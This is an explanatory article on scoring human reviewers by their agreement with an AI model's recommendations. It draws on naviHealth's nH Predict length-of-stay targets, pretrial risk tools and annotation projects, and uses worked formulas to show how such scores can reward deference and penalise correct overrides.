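# Scoring human reviewers by their agreement with an AI model

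## What an agreement score is and why organisations use one

Many organisations have a person check an algorithm's recommendation before a decision takes effect, as insurers do with claims, courts with bail and hospitals with scans. An agreement score rates that person by the share of their decisions that match a model's output. A higher share counts as better work, so whoever uses the score is treating the model's output as the right answer.

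A hospital might ask a health insurer for ten more days of rehabilitation for a patient with a broken hip. The insurer's AI model recommends denying the request, but a reviewer reads the physiotherapist's notes and approves the stay because the patient lives alone up two flights of stairs and cannot yet climb one. The month's quality report lists the case as a mismatch with the model, which lowers the reviewer's score. Nobody has checked whether the approval was right, and denying the request after four seconds would not have lowered the score.

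### Terms

A reviewer here is a person who must accept or change a model's recommendation on a case. An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation. In exposed review, the reviewer can see the model's output while judging the case, as the claims reviewer could. In blind review, the reviewer judges the case before seeing the output, or without ever seeing it.

It matters whether reviewers see the model's answer before judging, because people anchor on what they see first. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes the Rubber-Stamp Effect, the usual failure of exposed review, in which people short of time see the machine's answer before forming a view and go along with it even when it is wrong. Blind review avoids this anchoring, but unaided experts tire, contradict themselves and miss details, so their judgments,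 though independent of the model, are not necessarily right.

A reference standard is whatever an organisation treats as the right answer when it measures someone's accuracy. The term comes from medical testing. In its guidance for test manufacturers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines it as "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence" of a condition. The standard must not include the result of the test being evaluated. The FDA uses "accuracy" to mean agreement with a reference standard. It asks manufacturers to report agreement with anything else only as agreement, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong."

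The same guidance contains a warning that applies almost unchanged to reviewers. Agreement will be poor if a new test is better than the method it is compared with, but it may be just as poor if the new test is worse, and no statistical technique can tell the two cases apart. If the claims reviewer is treated as the new test and the model as the comparison method, the lost mark could mean that the reviewer did better than the model or that the reviewer did worse.

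### Three forms of the score

The simplest form of agreement score compares the reviewer's decisions with the recommendations he or she saw, so the score is one minus the reviewer's override rate. The claims reviewer works under this kind of score. Case managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, worked under roughly the same kind. Their target was to keep nursing-home stays within 3%, and later 1%, of the days an algorithm projected, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

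In a second-model audit, the organisation checks the reviewer's decisions against the output of a different model, usually afterwards. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) give an unusually well-documented example in *Auto-Features*. They were building a collection of car advertisements in which student annotators linked phrases such as "heated seats" to entries in the manufacturer's catalogue. A language model then redid all 5,440 linking records, and the team scored each of 44 annotator identities against the model's output. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement chance would give.

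The team had decided in advance to flag an annotator only for agreeing poorly with both the model and fellow annotators. But few records had two human answers, and the team flagged nobody under this rule. It then removed two annotator identities based only on their agreement with the model. One had a kappa of 0.03 on 6 records and the other 0.23 on 24, while two humans typically reached 0.64. Before removing them, the team read every affected record by hand and found that both had misread the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The team then replaced the 30 records with the model's own answers. The removals seem justified because the team had read the records, and an organisation that skips this step would have only the low score as evidence.

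A study at a hospital trust in the English Midlands shows how much difference it makes to check disagreements before counting them as errors. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) ran software over about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans and the radiologists' reports on them, looking for findings that the reports had left out. The software flagged 330. Two senior radiologists, with a third to settle disputes, confirmed 63. Had the trust deducted a mark for every flag, about four in five deductions would have been unjustified. Of the 109 flags for lung nodules, 65 arose because the text-reading software did not recognise the radiologists' wording, such as "lesion". A current language model would probably recognise the synonyms, so that proportion is dated. The senior radiologists examined only the flagged cases, so the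 study does not show how many findings both the software and the original radiologist missed.

The reviewer does not see the second model's answer in this kind of audit, but the audit can still change what the reviewer does. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines this effect in tennis, where an algorithm can overturn an umpire's call. It explains that when a person acts first and accurate review follows, the person may shift their threshold for making a call, and so trade one type of error for another.

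The third form is the hardest to spot because it looks like ordinary accuracy. The organisation grades reviewers against an answer key that people made with a model's help. Each entry in the key is a model-assisted label, which means that a person approved or edited it after seeing the model's suggestion. The car-advertisement collection also contains such labels. For its "human-gold" layer, a language model first marked the phrases and shortlisted catalogue entries, and annotators then corrected and completed the results. Anyone graded against that layer is therefore graded partly on agreement with the model.

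How much this matters depends on how carefully people corrected the model's suggestions. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites evidence that a language model's first-draft labels can lower human accuracy where the model is wrong, because annotators adopt them uncritically. The FDA objects to the equivalent practice in diagnostics, comparing a test with a procedure that already includes the test's own result, because it tends to overstate agreement. An answer key can avoid this flaw. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes measuring both human teams and language models against a curated "golden" set of decisions. This tests the model as well as the people, provided that the model's own suggestions did not shape the set.

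### Why organisations choose it

Employers want to know how often their reviewers are right. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from TSPA, the professional association for people who police online platforms, defines quality as the correctness of decisions, whether made by humans or automated systems. Quality is difficult to measure this way because the correct answer is hard to obtain.

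The outcome that shows whether a decision was right often comes too late for a monthly quality report. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may wait months to learn whether the police arrest that person again, and a doctor who ends a course of treatment may wait longer to learn whether the patient relapses.

Sometimes a decision itself prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay, but not whether those it refused would have. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in loans, school admissions, hiring, healthcare and bail, where only released defendants have the chance to reoffend. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg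 and Greenes in 1983. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, nobody knows for certain which of the others were ill. An organisation scoring its reviewers will therefore eventually see mistaken approvals in its records, as unpaid loans or new arrests, but will miss most mistaken refusals.

When there is no later outcome to check a judgement against, experts have to supply the answer, and experts are expensive. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two medical systems. The makers of a surgical risk calculator could check its predictions against what had happened to 1.4 million patients, because hospitals had already recorded the deaths and complications. The makers of a model that reads photographs of the retina had no such record, so they validated it against the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists.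 Free text is even harder for experts to check at scale. One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week, far more than clinicians could read, so developers now use models to grade the notes. When one such model replaced an expert panel in rating clinical texts, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of the comparisons. That figure concerns the grading of machines' work, but anyone grading people's work faces the same temptation to replace experts with a model.

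Even a prompt and complete record of outcomes would not settle whether a reviewer decided well. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological paper on measuring the quality of decisions, points out that a good decision can turn out badly through luck, so scoring by outcomes alone measures the wrong thing. A loan officer who approves a sound application has not erred if a fire at the borrower's workplace later leads to a default. The paper's alternative is a key listing the right choice in every case, but its researchers could not credibly produce one under realistic experimental conditions, so a claims department probably can't either.

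A model's output, by contrast, is instant, costs very little, and exists for every case. In exposed review it is already in the database, because the reviewer saw it. Coverage seems to be a large part of the appeal. Google Cloud says in the documentation for its call-centre scoring product that manual review often covers less than 1% of conversations, and it offers to score all of them. Google Cloud is describing its own product, but the complaint about low coverage is fair, because an employee whose rating rests on a handful of calls has reason to feel that chance decided it.

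Gaps in regulation also encourage organisations to use agreement scores. Many rules require a human to oversee an algorithm's decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that these policies reject rubber-stamping but give no standard for telling when oversight is meaningful. An organisation that has to show its reviewers are doing something will look for a number, and agreement is the most readily available one.

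Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam in which managers were supposed to award bonuses for outcomes. The managers often paid less to people who had departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so had produced the better result. These managers could see the outcomes, so a lack of outcome data may not fully explain grading by agreement, and some people seem to do it even without a formal score.

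### Three things it is not

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study of flight crews who followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and who cross-checked less when the automation was there. People can show this bias whether or not an employer scores their agreement with a model. An agreement score may well encourage the bias by rewarding it, but a high score does not prove bias, because a careful reviewer working with an excellent model will also agree with it most of the time.

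Agreement between independent human raters is a different measurement with a similar name. Radiology departments have relied on it for years. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, call consistency between radiologists the accepted "surrogate indicator" of excellence. "Surrogate" is the right word, since two radiologists can make the same mistake. Neither radiologist's reading is assumed to be correct, so when they differ, the natural next step is to look at the scan again. With an agreement score, the model's answer is assumed to be correct before anyone checks.

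An agreement percentage alone does not show whether the people or the model are being tested. Researchers often use it to test the model. The "Alternative Annotator Test", which *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes, compares a model with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples to decide whether it could replace one of them. Ventirozos and colleagues tested both. They first measured the model against their annotators and cautiously concluded that it was as reliable as one additional human annotator. Then they screened the annotators against it. One additional annotator's opinion would not normally be enough to remove a colleague, so their rule also required poor agreement with other people.

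Finally, an organisation can monitor its override rate without using it to judge anyone, though the calculation may be the same as for the simplest agreement score. A sudden rise in overrides might mean that the model is receiving a new kind of case or that a team has misunderstood a policy, and either is worth investigating. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses a model in a similar way. Two rounds of human ratings of English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations barely agreed with each other, while a Gemini model agreed much better with one round than with the other. The paper treats the gap as a reason to investigate the ratings further. For reviewers, monitoring and judging differ in their consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists among its principles of oversight that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career,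 but an agreement score makes overriding count against them.

### The 1,000 cases

To see what the score does, suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims that each need a yes or a no, and a model makes a recommendation on every one. A panel of independent doctors sets the reference standard by reading every file in full, without seeing the model's output. By that standard, the model is right on 900 claims and wrong on 100, so its model accuracy, q, is 90%.

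The insurer does not have the panel's answers. Its managers may know from an earlier trial that the model is right about nine times in ten, but they cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong. They can still compute an exact agreement score from the model's 1,000 recommendations and the reviewers' 1,000 decisions. Since each claim has only two possible answers, an override either corrects one of the 100 wrong recommendations or replaces one of the 900 right ones with a wrong decision. The managers cannot distinguish these two cases in their data.

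## Where reviewers are scored this way

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, has scored staff much like that imaginary insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay by matching their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to similar people among 6 million past patients.

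In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents about naviHealth's 3% and 1% targets for keeping stays close to those estimates. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their series in full. naviHealth also worked for Humana and many regional insurers, so the practice may have affected the care of more than 15 million people.

### Who was scored, and against what

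naviHealth applied the target to its case managers, the nurses and therapists who follow patients through a stay. The company calls them care coordinators, and about 1,500 of them handle continuing stays, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A case manager may approve more days but may not refuse them. One who cannot establish that a patient still qualifies passes the file to a medical director, a physician who decides whether to end coverage. Approving days beyond the estimate is therefore the override, and case managers have the power to make it.

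The 3% target applied in 2022 and the 1% target in 2023. naviHealth added up the stays of each case manager's patients before comparing them with the projections. If nH Predict projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days under the 1% target.

This is a looser version of the agreement score because it compares totals and ignores individual decisions. Suppose the software projects ten days for each of ten patients, and five stay for 14 days while the other five leave after six. Every projection is wrong by four days, but the total is 100, so the case manager meets the target. If nine patients leave on day ten and the last stays two days longer, the total is 102 and the case manager misses it. The limit also seems to work in only one direction. A patient who stays too long counts against the case manager, while one who leaves early frees up days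 for another patient.

The 2023 target document said the total included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. A patient projected to stay 17 days who goes back to hospital after three would free up 14 days for the case manager's other patients. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the target tightened by less than the drop from 3% to 1% suggests.

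Former employees told STAT that case managers who missed the target risked discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The only former case manager who gave her name, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork. Her account supports the claim that the target counted in decisions about people's jobs, but it doesn't show whether missing it alone would have been enough to get someone fired.

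When staff repeatedly tried to extend care beyond the projection, managers asked whether those staff needed retraining. A training document told case managers that if a nursing home said a patient was not safe to leave, they should explain that the projection came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Even so, the question puts the burden of proof on whoever disagrees with the software.

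Appeals could also count against a case manager. A patient can appeal the end of coverage to an outside contractor that works for Medicare, and an appeal typically added several days to the stay. Lynch said that naviHealth tracked appeals by case manager and that a supervisor told her that her numbers were too high. The contractor was the closest this system had to an independent check. When it ruled for the patient, it had found the extra days justified, but those days presumably still counted toward the case manager's total. naviHealth said it asked about appeals to learn which problems patients still had.

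### How much room 1% leaves

A 1% margin is very small given how much stroke recovery varies. One case manager who spoke to STAT had 27 patients, including a man projected to stay 17 days. If all 27 had the same projection, their stays would total 459 days, so a 1% margin would be less than five days for the whole group and a 3% margin less than 14. One patient who caught pneumonia could stay long enough to use up either margin.

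A rough calculation shows how much of the result would be luck. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but individual patients typically leave about eight days earlier or later than projected (a standard deviation of eight days). These differences partly cancel out in a group. For n patients projected to stay 17 days each, the typical error in the total, as a share of the projected days, is 8 ÷ (17 × √n). With 27 patients that is about 9%, so a case manager would exceed the 1% limit nearly half the time by chance. Over a year at the same pace, with about 580 patients, the typical error would be about 2%, and the chance of exceeding the limit would be about three in ten.

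The eight days are an assumption, but the problem would disappear only if individual recoveries were extraordinarily predictable. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data. Across 50,000 patients, the same formula gives a typical error of about 0.2%, so 1% may be a sensible margin for the whole company. A single case manager's result depends heavily on luck and on how willing they are to let stays end on the projected day.

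### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors made those decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson added that the length-of-stay target was one of several performance measures, and that if a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons and would not judge anyone on that number alone. The former case managers remembered supervisors who were intensely focused on the target.

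A naviHealth vice-president repeated under oath in February 2026 that the company does not use nH Predict to deny care. She said the tool helps set the date when a case manager reviews whether a patient still qualifies, though the case manager makes the final decision on the schedule.

UnitedHealth Group then argued that the case managers' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit. It said that case managers cannot deny coverage, so their targets could not show that physicians had relied on the tool. That may be right about the physicians' reasoning, but case managers can approve more days without sending the file to a physician. A target that makes them less willing to approve days sends more files to physicians, who may deny coverage. The tool will then have affected the outcome even if the physician never looks at its projection.

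There is also evidence that at least one physician did look at the tool's prediction. nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Records obtained by STAT show that a naviHealth medical director cited that figure two days before the denial, when asserting that she no longer qualified. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so it is weak evidence of what medical directors do now. But the director's use of the figure is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's statement in 2023 that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations".

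In 2021, after the purchase, staff in at least two states also objected that physicians were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor conceded that one physician "isn't necessarily reading" everything the staff wrote. naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case. If the complaints were accurate, a case manager's careful argument for more days could fail because the physician hadn't read it.

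Medicare's regulator has since limited what insurers may do with such tools. It told STAT that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient. The rule restricts the stated grounds for a denial, which need not include a staff target. An insurer could therefore follow the rule on paper while the target still influenced the person assembling the case.

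### Why the projections can look accurate

nH Predict estimates when a patient will leave. But patients often leave when the insurer stops paying, because few families can afford a nursing home. Suppose the tool projects 17 days for a woman who would need 25 before she could manage her own stairs. Her case manager, mindful of the target, does not approve more time. Payment stops on day 17 and she goes home. The records now show a projected stay of 17 days and an actual stay of 17 days. Anyone who checks the tool against those records will conclude that it was exactly right, and will see no trace of the eight days she went without.

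The records can show that a projection was too short only if the patient stays after payment ends. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm projected a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon after that date, but her daughter kept her in the nursing home. She left after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, and a judge later ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. If she had left when payment ended, the records would have shown a short stay close to the projection.

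This makes the target partly self-justifying. When staff follow the projections more closely, the projections appear more accurate, and holding staff to them seems more reasonable.

Even without a target, past stays were a doubtful guide to how long patients needed care. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay also depends on family support, access to the home and ability to pay. Some of the past stays that nH Predict draws on presumably ended because patients could no longer pay. A better test would compare its projections with independent clinicians' judgments of when patients could safely go home. When the series appeared, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's real-world performance.

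### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

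In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on care. So the case may end without a ruling on whether nH Predict is accurate or whether the staff target was reasonable.

The lawsuit may still reveal how the target worked. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of case managers and medical directors, going back to November 2017. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, so the plaintiffs should be able to compare practices before and after. The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's data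 or source code, and it postponed the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the paragraph that alleges the 1% target. The denial is hard to interpret because a company spokesperson had discussed the target with STAT in 2023. The same paragraph also alleges that UnitedHealth deliberately limited its employees' discretion and fired those who deviated, and the company may be disputing only those allegations, not the target's existence.

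*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. The two sides can gather facts until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Pretrial services

Some agreement scores apply to whole agencies or courts. In the United States, pretrial services agencies assess people awaiting trial, recommend to a judge whether to release them, and supervise those the judge releases. Many use a risk tool, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new charge. In *Measuring What Matters* (2011), the National Institute of Corrections, part of the US Department of Justice, proposed a set of measures for these agencies, including two forms of agreement score.

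The recommendation rate is the percentage of cases in which an agency follows its own risk-assessment criteria when it recommends release or detention. The concurrence rate is the percentage of defendants whose supervision level or detention status matches their assessed risk. The concurrence rate falls when a judge detains a low-risk defendant or an agency places one under strict supervision.

Both measures use the risk assessment as the standard, so neither can show whether a departure from it was wise. They can still be useful. For example, a low concurrence rate might show that a court is jailing many people whom its own tool rates as low-risk, which is worth knowing even if some of those decisions turn out to be right. Because the rates combine many people's decisions, a single justified override does little harm to anyone's record.

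The guide also lists measures of what happens after release, including the share of supervised defendants who attend every court date and the share who face no new charge. An agency whose concurrence rate falls can check whether more defendants are missing court. This check covers only released defendants, but naviHealth's target included no comparable check. A patient's quick return to hospital could even help a case manager meet the target. If an agency required each officer to meet a set recommendation rate and disciplined those who fell short, its officers would be in much the same position as naviHealth's case managers.

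### What is documented and what is alleged

naviHealth clearly had a target, since it appears in internal documents and the company has discussed it publicly. It is less certain how harshly managers enforced it, because that evidence comes from a handful of former employees. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) goes further and alleges that naviHealth instructs staff not to deviate from the tool at all. The allegation is made "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think it is true but have not yet proved it.

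Potter explains that the lawsuit's most widely repeated figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is actually the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure is weak evidence about denials in general. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but it cites a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

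Potter gives more relevant figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 denials, about 96 would be reversed, 24 upheld and 880 never appealed. If the appeal decisions were correct, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the 880 were wrong. These figures cover all insurers and many kinds of care, so they do not measure nH Predict's accuracy either.

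*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth Group notes that the Senate report also discusses other tools, including one for automatic authorisation. The figures also stop before the 1% target began, so they cannot show its effect.

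These examples don't show how common the practice is, because employers that score their staff this way have little reason to disclose it. The public knows about naviHealth's target because reporters obtained confidential documents, and about the two annotators removed from the car-advertisement project because the researchers reported removing them in a paper.

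## What the score measures, worked out in numbers

naviHealth's records do not show when each patient could safely have gone home, so nobody can calculate how far its target departed from good decisions. The imaginary insurer is easier to study, because its panel of doctors has settled which 900 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are right and which 100 are wrong.

An agreement score uses the model's recommendations as the answer key, including the wrong ones. On the 900 claims that the model got right, a reviewer gains a mark for a right decision and loses one for a wrong decision. On the other 100, a reviewer gains a mark for agreeing with the wrong recommendation and loses one for correcting it.

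### Reviewers who judge for themselves

In blind review, a reviewer matches the model when both are right or both are wrong. If the reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, the chance that both are right is the reviewer's unaided accuracy, p, times the model's accuracy, q. The chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. Adding the two gives:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

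Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use the same formula in *Beyond accuracy* to work out how often a person and an image-recognition program would both be right or both be wrong by chance.

Suppose a model makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, and an expert judges 97% of each group correctly. The expert agrees with 873 of the right recommendations and 3 of the wrong ones, which makes 876 matches and a score of 87.6%. Of the 124 marks the expert loses, 97 are for correcting the model. A weak reviewer who judges 80% of each group correctly agrees with 720 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, which makes 740 matches and a score of 74%.

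So the score puts these two in the right order. Rearranging the formula shows why:

agreement = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

When q is 90%, each extra percentage point of a reviewer's accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score. The score rises with the reviewer's accuracy as long as the model is right more than half the time. If the model were right exactly half the time, everyone would score 50%, and if it were right less often, the best reviewers would score lowest. An insurer whose reviewers all judge blind could rank them by agreement, at least over many cases. If it knew q, it could also calculate the expert's 97% accuracy from the 87.6% score.

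The score is still not an accuracy figure, since a reviewer who never made a mistake would score only 90%. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, shows the problem with the roles reversed, by scoring simulated software against an imperfect answer key from simulated people. One program found 81% of the relevant documents and another found 77%, but both appeared to find 63% when measured against the key. With only 100 documents, the imperfect key also hid the difference between the programs.

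### Reviewers who copy

In exposed review, a reviewer can match the model without judging the case at all. Let d, for deference, be the share of cases on which the reviewer simply copies. Every copied case is a match, and the remaining cases match at the same rate as in blind review:

agreement = d + (1 − d)[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The copied decisions are right as often as the model is, and the others are right as often as the reviewer is:

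accuracy = dq + (1 − d)p

Someone who copies everything scores 100% and is 90% accurate. The insurer would get the same decisions with no reviewer.

If the weak reviewer copies the model's decision on half of the 1,000 files, all 500 copied decisions match, as do 370 of the other 500. The score is then 87%, almost level with the expert's 87.6%, but the weak reviewer's accuracy is only 85%, 12 points below the expert's. To reach 87% through better judgement alone, the weak reviewer would have to raise their unaided accuracy from 80% to just over 96%, which is much harder than copying half the files.

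Copying the model more often raises the score of any reviewer who doesn't already match it on every case. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the reviewer or the model is more accurate. For every additional 10% of cases on which the expert copies the model, their score rises by 1.24 points and their accuracy falls by 0.7 points. If the expert, who is the insurer's best reviewer, copied the model on half the cases, the score that the insurer rewards would rise to 93.8%, while their wrong decisions would increase from 30 to 65.

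For the weak reviewer, who is less accurate than the model, copying raises both agreement and accuracy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that this situation is realistic. In its experiment, people judged whether statements were true while they could see an AI's estimate. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. They gave it too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. An agreement score would usefully encourage such people to follow the AI more. But copying can never make a reviewer more accurate than the model, and the organisation can have the model's accuracy without paying for a review. The best design in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones.

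Part of the problem is that the score counts matches that involve no deference. The expert would have matched the model on 876 claims without seeing its output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance using only the cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The expert follows the model on none of their 124 disagreements, while the weak reviewer follows it on about half of their 260. This measure separates the two reviewers, but it requires knowing what each would have decided alone, which ordinary exposed review doesn't record.

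### Two kinds of override

The copying formulas assume that reviewers copy at random, when in practice they may choose carefully which recommendations to change. To allow for this, let r be the correct override rate, the share of the model's wrong recommendations that the reviewer changes. Let s be the wrong override rate, the share of its right recommendations that the reviewer changes. The agreement score is whatever remains after subtracting both kinds of override:

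agreement = 1 − [(1 − q)r + qs]

Accuracy starts from the model's own accuracy, gains from correct overrides and loses from wrong ones:

accuracy = q + (1 − q)r − qs

A wrong override lowers both numbers. A correct override raises accuracy and lowers the score.

Reviewer X overrides all 100 wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. Reviewer Y overrides 100 right recommendations and none of the wrong ones. Both override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, so both score 90%, but X is 100% accurate and Y is 80% accurate.

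Y is only slightly less accurate than a reviewer who overrides 100 claims at random. That reviewer would correct about 10 errors and introduce about 90, ending up 82% accurate. The example of Y is therefore less contrived than it may seem, though few people are wrong every time they disagree with a model.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, work out the range of accuracy possible at each level of agreement. If the model is 90% accurate, a reviewer who scores 90% could have any accuracy from 80% to 100%, as X and Y illustrate. At a score of 95% the range is 85% to 95%, and at 100% the reviewer's accuracy must be exactly 90%.

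Their result also lets a manager who knows q draw some safe conclusions from a score. If the score is above 90%, the reviewer must have accepted some of the model's errors. A reviewer who scores 95% has made only 50 overrides, so at least 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations stood. If the score is below 80%, the reviewer must be less accurate than the model, because at most 100 of the more than 200 overrides can be correct. The weak reviewer's blind score of 74% falls in this range. The insurer can conclude very little from a score near 90%.

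Subtracting one formula from the other gives the gap between accuracy and the score:

accuracy = agreement + (1 − q)(2r − 1)

The wrong override rate cancels out, so the score's error depends only on how many of the model's mistakes the reviewer catches. With this model, the error can reach 10 points in either direction. The score makes reviewers look better than they are if they catch fewer than half of the mistakes, and worse if they catch more. With a 99% accurate model, the maximum error would shrink to one point, but the score would still penalise reviewers for correcting the ten remaining wrong recommendations, the only ones they could improve.

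*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, points out the same limitation. Common measures track how often people adopt advice but not whether they were right to. The review found 13 studies that separately measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and 8 that measured under-reliance (rejecting right advice). In the terms used here, over-reliance is 1 − r and under-reliance is s.

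An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows why it helps to report r and s separately. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Three car experts had already set the right answers without seeing the AI's advice. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each verdict.

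| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct override rate (r) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Wrong override rate (s) | 32.2% | 22.6% |

The second group agreed more and was more accurate, so an agreement score would have ranked the groups correctly. But it would not have shown that the second group caught fewer of the AI's errors. The evidence for that drop is modest. The differences in correct overrides across all four groups in the experiment could have been chance. When the groups were combined, the rate was 35.8% for everyone who saw the separate verdicts and 41.9% for everyone who did not, a difference that narrowly passed the usual statistical test. Both groups in the table were less accurate than the AI, so following it more could improve their results even as they missed more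 of its mistakes.

### Correcting for chance

An organisation might hope to fix the score by using Cohen's kappa, the measure with which Ventirozos and colleagues screened their annotators. Kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The expected agreement depends on how often the model and the reviewer each give each answer. If each denies half of all claims, they would agree half the time by chance. Kappa then equals twice the agreement score, minus one, so the ranking of reviewers doesn't change. X and Y both get a kappa of 0.80, and the reviewer who always copies the model gets 1.

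The problem is worse when one outcome is rare. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 claims deserve denial, and the model is still 90% accurate on both kinds of claim. It recommends denying 180 claims, of which 90 deserve denial and 90 deserve approval. X corrects every error and so denies 100 claims. Y corrects none, and if Y's 100 wrong overrides are spread evenly across the model's right recommendations, Y denies 260.

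Both reviewers agree with the model on 90% of claims. X approves most claims, as the model does, so the agreement expected by chance is higher for X, at about 76%, than for Y, at about 65%. This gives X a kappa of 0.59 and Y a kappa of 0.71. Y therefore scores higher than X, even though Y is wrong on 200 claims and X is never wrong.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Agreement score | Kappa if half the claims deserve denial | Kappa if a tenth do |
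|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, judging blind | 97% | 87.6% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Weak reviewer, judging blind | 80% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
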